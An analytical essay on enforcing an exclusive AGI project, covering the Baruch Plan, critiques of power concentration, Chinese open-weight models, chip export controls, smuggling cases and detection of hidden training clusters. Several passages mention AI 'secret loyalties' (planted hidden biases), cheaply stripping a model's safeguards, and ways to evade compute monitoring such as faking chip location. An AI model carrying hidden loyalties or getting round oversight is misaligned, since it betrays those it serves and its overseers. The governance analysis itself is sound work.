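In 1946 the United States proposed an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work to the Soviet Union, which was able to refuse. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, originally proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and license harmless uses. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the report as seeing "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection and similar policing. An authority that did the dangerous work itself would understand the technology well enough to recognise misuse. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report deliberately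 left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to negotiate at the United Nations, kept the authority and added penalties for violations. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he named five offences, from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalties. He reasoned that a state seizing one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

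Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and compliance checks afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto, and neither side changed its position. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the UN's atomic commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

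Both the Soviets and the Americans had reasons to refuse an agreement even without Baruch's penalties. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, does write that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal version, and quotes Oppenheimer's verdict that Baruch's was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted no interference or control from outside, and an authority that owned Soviet mines and ran Soviet plants would have meant both. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. They already had a bomb project, with help from spies at Los Alamos.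 The Americans would not surrender their bombs while they feared Soviet troops in Europe.

The monopoly might not have lasted even if Stalin had signed. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved too abundant for anyone to control all the mines. Chips are much harder to produce than ore, but training methods that need less compute could undermine a FLOP limit in a similar way. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that followed in 1953, offered nuclear knowledge in exchange for promises not to build weapons, but recipients including India and Pakistan later built them. MacAskill's plan is more cautious because it would let outsiders use the project's models without giving them the weights.

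His plan also differs from Baruch's on the veto. Baruch wanted no country, including the United States, to be able to veto punishment. In Intelsat for AGI, enforcement counts as a major decision, so Washington's 52% would let it veto any penalty, even one against itself.

### What would show that agreement can replace force

If China stopped its largest training runs while its companies were only months behind, and let others verify it, this would be strong evidence that a monopoly can rest on agreement, because China would have chosen not to compete when it could. A Chinese purchase of shares would be much weaker evidence, because China could invest and keep training. A treaty among allies would prove little, and so would promises from countries that could not train a frontier model anyway. Bostrom thinks that even great powers might hold back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing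 was likely to end in catastrophe, so progress in convincing governments of the danger would also be some evidence.

The United States, too, would have to give something up early, whereas in 1946 it offered to disarm last. If it let its partners switch off data centres on American soil, it would be taking a risk before it had AGI, while the partners could still object effectively. The founders could test American compliance on an ordinary model. If the United States wanted to release the model and four other founders refused, the release would fail under the voting rules, and everyone could see whether the United States complied.

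## The case that enforcement would be worse than the rivals it removes

Even if Washington kept every promise it made to its partners, an exclusive project would put its competitors out of business, and some critics think this would be more dangerous than letting them operate. Their moral and political objection is that nobody would be left who could hold the project to its promises. A practical objection is that the monopoly would fail because too many people already have the technology.

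### Checks that a monopolist can ignore

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar define centralising as merging the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. They are very unsure whether this would be good, but their best guess is that it would do net harm by concentrating power.

Much of Davidson and Hadshar's argument concerns who could catch a developer misusing its AI. Competitors' staff have the skill to recognise abuse and a commercial reason to publicise it, and they would lose both if the government closed their companies. Davidson and Hadshar worry especially about secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI favour its developers or some small group. These loyalties are easier to plant undetected when there are fewer independent experts.

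Competition also limits what a company can keep for itself. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to rivals that sell a better one, whereas a monopolist could withhold its best model and lose nothing. The government could order the project to sell access, let other firms adapt its models, and forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But these rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

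The project would also grow closer to the government. Officials will work with AGI developers in any case, but Davidson and Hadshar expect deeper involvement with one project than with several, because there is only one president. The project would gain resources beyond AI, and it and the government would be less independent of each other. Enforcement adds to the problem, because the police and inspectors who closed the rivals would answer to a government that depended on the remaining project.

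They think China would probably respond to the closure of the other laboratories by speeding up. A government that had justified the closures as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down, even if its lead had grown. If it had closed the laboratories to gain time for safety, it might be unable to use that time.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, with little direct evidence, and Davidson and Hadshar list several ways they could be wrong. Governments might be unable to secure or regulate several projects, and China might not have the chips to speed up. Fierce competition could even make it easier for a chief executive to plant a secret loyalty, by giving them an excuse to skip internal checks. Davidson and Hadshar also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone with a higher estimate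 might accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk.

Anyone who designs an exclusive project has to explain why it would still obey its checks once it was powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill proposed giving foreign governments kill switches and parts of the key, but a purely national project would have no foreign partners to hold them.

### One bad project or one good one

A reader answered Davidson and Hadshar with a version of Bostrom's urn, in which one misaligned AI could destroy everyone because attack is easier than defence. Davidson replied that one good project might also save everyone. It could find a way to make AI safe, or produce convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous, and regulators could then demand that every other developer respond.

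Suppose, for illustration, that each of five projects has an independent 40% chance of learning how to make its AI safe. There is then a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all five do. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success protects everyone, but much worse if a single failure is fatal.

Davidson thinks one success matters more now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and able to design weapons that could end the world. If so, a government should keep several projects open now and close them later. That would be hard to time, because an enforcement apparatus takes years to build and the government would have to start building it while it still wanted the competition.

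### A monopoly that the market keeps undoing

Lawyers and economists who defend competition mostly address a different question. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether the AI market will settle on one firm or a few by itself. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, as with a railway line. Some antitrust scholars suspect that AI is one, because a model is expensive to train but cheap to use.

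Goldstein and Salib think followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a far better one for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research that made it possible. They also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $44 million in three years.

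Goldstein and Salib's figures bear on coercion, though that isn't their subject. If AI were a natural monopoly, a state that wanted one project could mostly leave the market alone. Otherwise, it would have to keep shutting down new competitors, and each year more organisations could afford to become one. They recall that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

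Goldstein and Salib want many companies to make large bets because nobody can predict which methods will work, and they expect a state-backed monopolist to make slower progress. This argument about innovation has less force against people who want an exclusive project for safety's sake, because they would welcome slower progress. Goldstein and Salib also set extinction risk aside as a separate matter, accept that governments should regulate AI for safety, and would even support a state-run laboratory with a specific goal that the market neglects.

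According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear that centralised control would weaken America and empower a few gatekeepers, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Huang's fear may be sincere, but his company also sells chips to many of the developers that an exclusive project would shut down.

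There is also a theoretical case against competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The result depends on speed and safety competing for the same budget. Davidson and Hadshar note that customers may demand safer systems, which would give competitors a reason to spend more on safety.

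### Models already in circulation

The practical objection has grown stronger in 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to trace. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the committees' figures. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so an enforcer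 could not find these models by looking for payments to China.

The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that removing the models would also take years and cost billions. Inspectors would have more trouble finding the models than the network equipment, because a radio on a mast is visible.

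Airbnb isn't a rival project, and running a model takes far less computing power than training a better one. But anyone who wanted to build a rival could start from the downloaded weights.

How good a start that is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and estimates vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates that the Chinese models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

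The House committees say that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds for cyberattacks. They cite an American developer's September report that the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is close to six, and Barry's estimate of six to seven months is also based on a Z.ai model. The committees' stronger point is that anyone can strip out such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. An exclusive project would do nothing about such attacks unless it also built defences.

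### Where the atomic comparison misleads

People who propose a monopoly on AI often have nuclear weapons in mind. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But most of the harm she describes from a model would come later, from the people who use it, rather than directly, as with a bomb. She cites two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a powerful, general capability that its users can go on improving.

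Nuclear controls therefore offer little guidance on how to stop publication. They also govern uranium, which is useful mainly for bombs and electricity. Inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring everyone who uses its electricity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology. The chips are general-purpose too, so to tell whether a cluster is training a forbidden model or doing ordinary business, inspectors would have to learn what its owner is using it for.

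Gibbons's point about single individuals also counts against exclusivity. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to one person. An exclusive project would bring AI closer to that arrangement by replacing several chief executives with one chain of command. Gibbons still wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and she doesn't conclude that the companies should be left alone.

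The historian Adam Tooze distrusts such comparisons altogether, arguing in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026) that they tend to comfort people. Governments managed the nuclear arms race, so invoking it suggests that they will manage this one too.

### What defenders of exclusivity can reply

Regulating several projects would also take coercion. The reader who replied to Davidson and Hadshar argued that letting a central body decide who may train which models, and how, is already centralisation. Davidson prefers to reserve that word for a single project with sole control of the technology, but he thinks the best arrangements with several projects would also control who may start new training runs. Washington has moved some way in this direction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that it intervened twice within five weeks, around the time of a June 2026 directive,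 to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

The two policies would therefore need many of the same chip registers, inspectors and penalties. One of Davidson and Hadshar's own safeguards would make the leading company sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, a considerable interference with its property. Licensing adds a lawful way for a careful company to continue, and it keeps other experts in business who can check the leader's claims. Critics of exclusivity can fairly object to losing these benefits, but they can't blame all the coercion on monopoly.

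Defenders can also say that even a leaky monopoly might extend the project's lead by months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that the current gaps between American and Chinese models don't show what would happen if the United States slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). An exclusive project that sold nobody access to its best models would cut off much of the distillation. Even without such a project, Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may widen the gap to as much as nine months.

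A nine-month lead would cover the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined, while a lead of 93 days would cover about half of it. But to get the nine-month lead, the project might have to keep its best AI from the public, which is one of the things Davidson and Hadshar fear.

The moral and practical objections can both be right, even though an incomplete monopoly cannot hold all the power, because enforcement works best on people who obey the law. American laboratories have known addresses and lawyers who tell them to comply, so they would close long before anyone found a hidden data centre or stopped a Chinese one. The United States could lose the competitors who might have exposed abuse at home and still face the rivals it feared most.

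### The questions in dispute

How bad this would be depends largely on how enforcement works in practice. The answers affect one another, because the better a government can control chips, the less it needs searches or force. Seven questions divide the two sides:

1. How much of the world's AI computing power can governments locate and control, and for how long would that stop a determined rival?
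2. Could enforcers find hidden training by watching a few large sites, or would they have to look inside ordinary companies?
3. What law would let a government close private developers, and what hearing or compensation would it owe them?
4. Would vetting keep the project's secrets, or would it drive away good researchers and silence the ones who saw abuse?
5. Would a state that distrusted the project admit inspectors, and could they find what it wanted to hide?
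6. Could sabotage or air strikes stop a nuclear-armed rival for long enough to justify the risk of war?
7. Could anyone dismantle the enforcement apparatus afterwards, given that emergency powers often outlast the emergency?

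## How far control of chips and data centres would go

Controlling chips is the mildest way to keep rivals out, because hardly anyone owns a frontier training cluster and a rule about hardware therefore burdens fewer people than a rule about knowledge. It may not be enough if the enforcer has to find small clusters, or if a rival can make its own chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

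A thief can copy the file that holds a trained model, or learn a training method, without taking either away from its owner. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes them the best point for governing AI. Large clusters fill big buildings and draw a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them.

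Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but manufactures none. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, with machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data fast enough, and almost all of that memory is made by two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China.

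The supply chain widens after chips leave the factory. Server makers build the chips into machines, distributors sell the machines to thousands of customers, and some customers resell them or rent them out. Most smuggling happens at this stage.

### The rules in the Scher draft

The halt that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 has the most detailed chip rules so far. It would limit the size of training runs, and it would also limit unmonitored hardware so that nobody could secretly exceed the training limit. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit.

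| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | Two weeks |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor | Up to four years |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned | Five months |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Four years |

These times assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and is busy half the time. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so 10^24 operations would take them 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume that the trainer uses less precise numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. They chose 16 H100-equivalents as the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site because few people would wait even two years.

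Within 120 days, each state would have to find every larger cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility, and submit a register of locations and serial numbers. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

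Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could immediately use simple methods, such as counting chips and installing security cameras. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. For a run between the two thresholds, a developer would hand over all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

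Scher and Thiergart also describe a milder check, which restricts the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to join a large training run, and the check would not require anyone to read the owner's code.

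An exclusive project would make the stricter inspections much harder to accept. Under a general halt, neither inspecting government has a frontier developer that could profit from what the inspectors see. The government behind an exclusive project would be reading the code of companies it had forbidden to compete with that project.

### Whom a 16-chip limit touches

Few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so the limit would affect almost no hobbyists, but it would affect many organisations. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed it, as does a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. University departments, hospitals, banks and start-ups with their own servers would have to open them to monitoring or move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way, but hospitals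 that keep servers on site to protect patients' records might disagree.

The draft can also cover hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it. About 50 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards have the computing capacity of 16 H100s, so a film-effects studio with that many might have to register.

The limit is this low because a cheat can save time by adding chips. At the same rate, about 250 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months and cost about $8 million at the 2025 price. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. So a cluster big enough to break the main rule within a few months may be too small to find by its building or power use. The enforcer would then need sales records,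 informants and police searches, and hardware control would no longer be the mild option. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

### Export controls since 2022

The American effort to keep advanced chips from China is the closest thing to a real test of such control. Its aim is more modest, since the US government wants to stay ahead of Chinese developers and has not tried to shut them all down.

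American policy has changed direction several times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the first controls to 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. In January 2025 it added a worldwide licensing system, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, and since January 2026 officials have considered such sales case by case.

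The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Earlier controls on shipping chips had done little to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced ones in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold works out at about 758 H100-equivalents, at one data centre or several linked ones. A customer with just under that much computing power could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so Scher and colleagues' rules would have to cover far smaller customers than the American rule does.

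The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting. A Malaysian firm may therefore need Washington's permission for a purchase that would only have to be reported if an American firm in Malaysia made it. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, quotes a former Malaysian deputy trade minister who expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across South-East Asia. Companies in the five countries bear much of the burden, although none of those countries is the rule's target. An exclusive project would impose similar burdens almost everywhere.

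Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both houses have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

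In four years, the United States has restricted the chip trade, taken a share of the proceeds and restricted it again. Chip controls cost the enforcing country's own companies a lot of money, and those companies lobby against them. A monopoly based on chip controls would need several governments to bear that cost for as long as the project lasted.

### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

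*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four American smuggling prosecutions, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, that follow the same pattern. A front company buys servers legally from an American supplier, the paperwork names a customer who never receives them, and a broker in South-East Asia sends them on to China. If all $974 million had been spent on H100s at the 2025 price, it would have bought about 31,000. A single buyer with all of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

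That total can include only part of what prosecutors allege in the largest case. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes another case, in which prosecutors accuse a chief executive of sending $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

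These cases are only the ones investigators found. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy institute at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries but says the exact volume is unknown. A leak of unknown size is tolerable for export controls as long as most Chinese developers still have too few chips, but an exclusive project would have to worry about any leak big enough to supply one rival.

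### Tracking chips after the sale

Governments could make smuggling harder by requiring chips to support location checks. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from a chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Several servers can confirm roughly where the chip is.

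Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, for instance by having another device reply from the approved site. Smugglers could also disconnect the chip from the internet. Officials would then have reason to investigate, but would not know where the chip had gone. CSET recommends combining location checks with physical inspections. It concludes that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but that it has serious shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

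Another of the three bills before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of tracking. An industry group that includes Nvidia called its requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its tool to verify where the chips are (Prokerala, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

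The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March is weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections, and that the bill calls for "periodic" visits without requiring surprise ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

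The bill's main tracking requirement also applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. An exclusive project would need to track chips at home anyway, because several of its most likely rivals are American companies. Congress would then have to extend the proposed requirement to domestic buyers.

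### Chips made in China

Tracking does nothing about chips a rival makes for itself. Meituan's model of June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips, shows that China no longer needs Nvidia for every competitive model. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government licensed the export of one to China in 2018, but let the licence lapse the next year under American pressure, before ASML had shipped the machine. SMIC makes advanced chips on older machines by repeating some of the printing steps, which takes longer and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. The American rule of November 2026 also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad.

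These obstacles limit how many chips China can make and how good they are, but a state willing to pay can do the same work with more chips and more electricity. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing China as a partner, so that inspectors would also watch Chinese factories. An American project without China's agreement would have no inspectors there, so the United States could only withhold machines and memory and hope that China was slow to replace them.

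### The attempt to corner uranium

The United States and Britain tried to control a key input once before. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium, under General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The richest known deposit was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where some of the ore was more than half uranium oxide. The two governments negotiated with Belgium and the mining company for the output, without consulting the Congolese. By the end of the war, Groves believed the Trust controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was partly why he thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb.

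The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb. Its search teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, which let it start its first reactor sooner. It then mined much poorer ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, some of it with forced labour. Groves had assumed that a rival would need ore about as good as his own, but Stalin was willing to commit enormous resources to using poor ore.

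The Allies used force as well as purchases. In March 1945 American bombers destroyed a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, which Soviet troops were about to reach. Groves later wrote that he had asked for the raid to keep the plant out of Soviet hands.

Chips are a better choke point than uranium in one important respect. Many countries have uranium ore, whereas a state that wants to make frontier chips has to reproduce machines that took ASML decades to develop. But China can make less efficient chips on older machines. An enforcer who assumes that a rival would not bother with such chips may repeat the mistake Groves made about the Soviet Union's low-grade ore.

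### How long hardware control would last

How far control would go depends mostly on how many chips a rival can obtain and how many it needs. Suppose a rival has a fixed stock of *H* chips and now needs *N* to train a given model. If the number needed falls to a third each year, as the trend in training methods suggests, the rival will have enough after log(*N*/*H*)/log 3 years. If a frontier run needs 30,000 H100s today, a rival with 3,000 hidden chips could match it in about two years, and one with 300 in a little over four. If the rival with 3,000 chips also doubled its stock every year, it would need only about 15 months.

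The rival would then have caught up with today's frontier, while the exclusive project would have advanced beyond it. That may be acceptable to people who mainly want the project to keep its lead, but it will not be to those who think any AI above a certain level could be catastrophic, because for them hardware control has failed as soon as one rival reaches that level.

Governments could replace some of these guesses with measurements. TSMC and the memory makers know roughly how many chips they have supplied, so a government could compare that number with the number owners can show inspectors. The shortfall would put an upper limit on hidden capacity outside China. But even a very good count might not be reassuring. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

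Engineers given a state's resources could also test whether the keys in tracked chips can be extracted, before anyone relies on them. Scher and colleagues expect chips that could resist a capable state to need another two to five years of development. For China, the most useful figure to track would be its annual output of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many good AI chips its factories can finish. If China made enough for several frontier clusters a year, withholding foreign chips would no longer keep it out.

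## How much surveillance it takes to find hidden and distributed training

A chip register covers only the chips that owners have declared or that inspectors have tracked from the factory. To find the rest, an enforcer has to investigate businesses and people who mostly have nothing to hide. The smaller the cluster that could break the rules, the more of them it has to investigate.

### The task that fails first

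*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcer's work into three tasks: stopping the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding hidden capacity, meaning enough chips unknown to the enforcer to break the rules. The paper reviews eight sets of proposals and assesses how well the measures would work as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

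Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones both stay manageable. Inspectors can watch each registered chip and cut the power to the building if they can't tell what the chip is doing. So few factories make advanced chips that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Secret factories become more plausible once simpler chips are sufficient, but a factory is still easier to find than the small clusters it would supply. Finding hidden computing capacity fails first, because a smaller site gives off weaker signs and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings.

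If governments tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, so they would need only one thorough search at the start. But that stock might already be large. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips as good as H100s could carry out about 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, but most of the untraced chips are probably in small lots with ordinary owners.

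Someone can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for the largest sites.

### What satellites and power meters can show

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s and their cooling. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it.

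Cooling equipment makes a large site detectable. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100s, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only about 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

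Electricity records have a similar weakness, because paper mills, cold stores and telephone exchanges draw power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of American businesses use about as much power as a cluster of 100 H100s.

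| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Heavy cooling on a small building | Smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Common types of chiller | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Very little | Millions of medium-sized businesses |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | Workshops, large houses |

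Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at 100. The last row uses the same figure of one kilowatt per chip for the 16-chip limit in the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted.

Detection is harder when developers try to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. However, their figure of 10,000 for reliable detection comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could block a search that is technically possible. Satellites can search without permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace, and getting power records requires the electricity company's cooperation.

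Governments may learn more about hidden training from people than from buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and governments have used both before. But these methods are less likely to expose small sites, which employ few people. If each person who knew about a hidden site independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to 500 people would have a 99% chance of being exposed that year, and a site known to 20 would have an 18% chance.

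### How fast the target shrinks

The lower the legal limit on training, the smaller the clusters that searchers must find. An H100 that is busy half the time performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a year. MacAskill's plan and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. Breaking that limit within a year would take about 63,000 H100s, which satellites would probably find. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which about 63 H100s could break in the same time.

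A high limit also has to fall over time to keep covering the same abilities, because the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about 2.1 years and 100 in 4.2. In about four years, the site would shrink from one that satellites reliably find to one that fits in a container. A run of 10^26 FLOP now occupies 30,000 H100s for three months. In a little under seven years, 16 H100s would reach the same ability in the same time.

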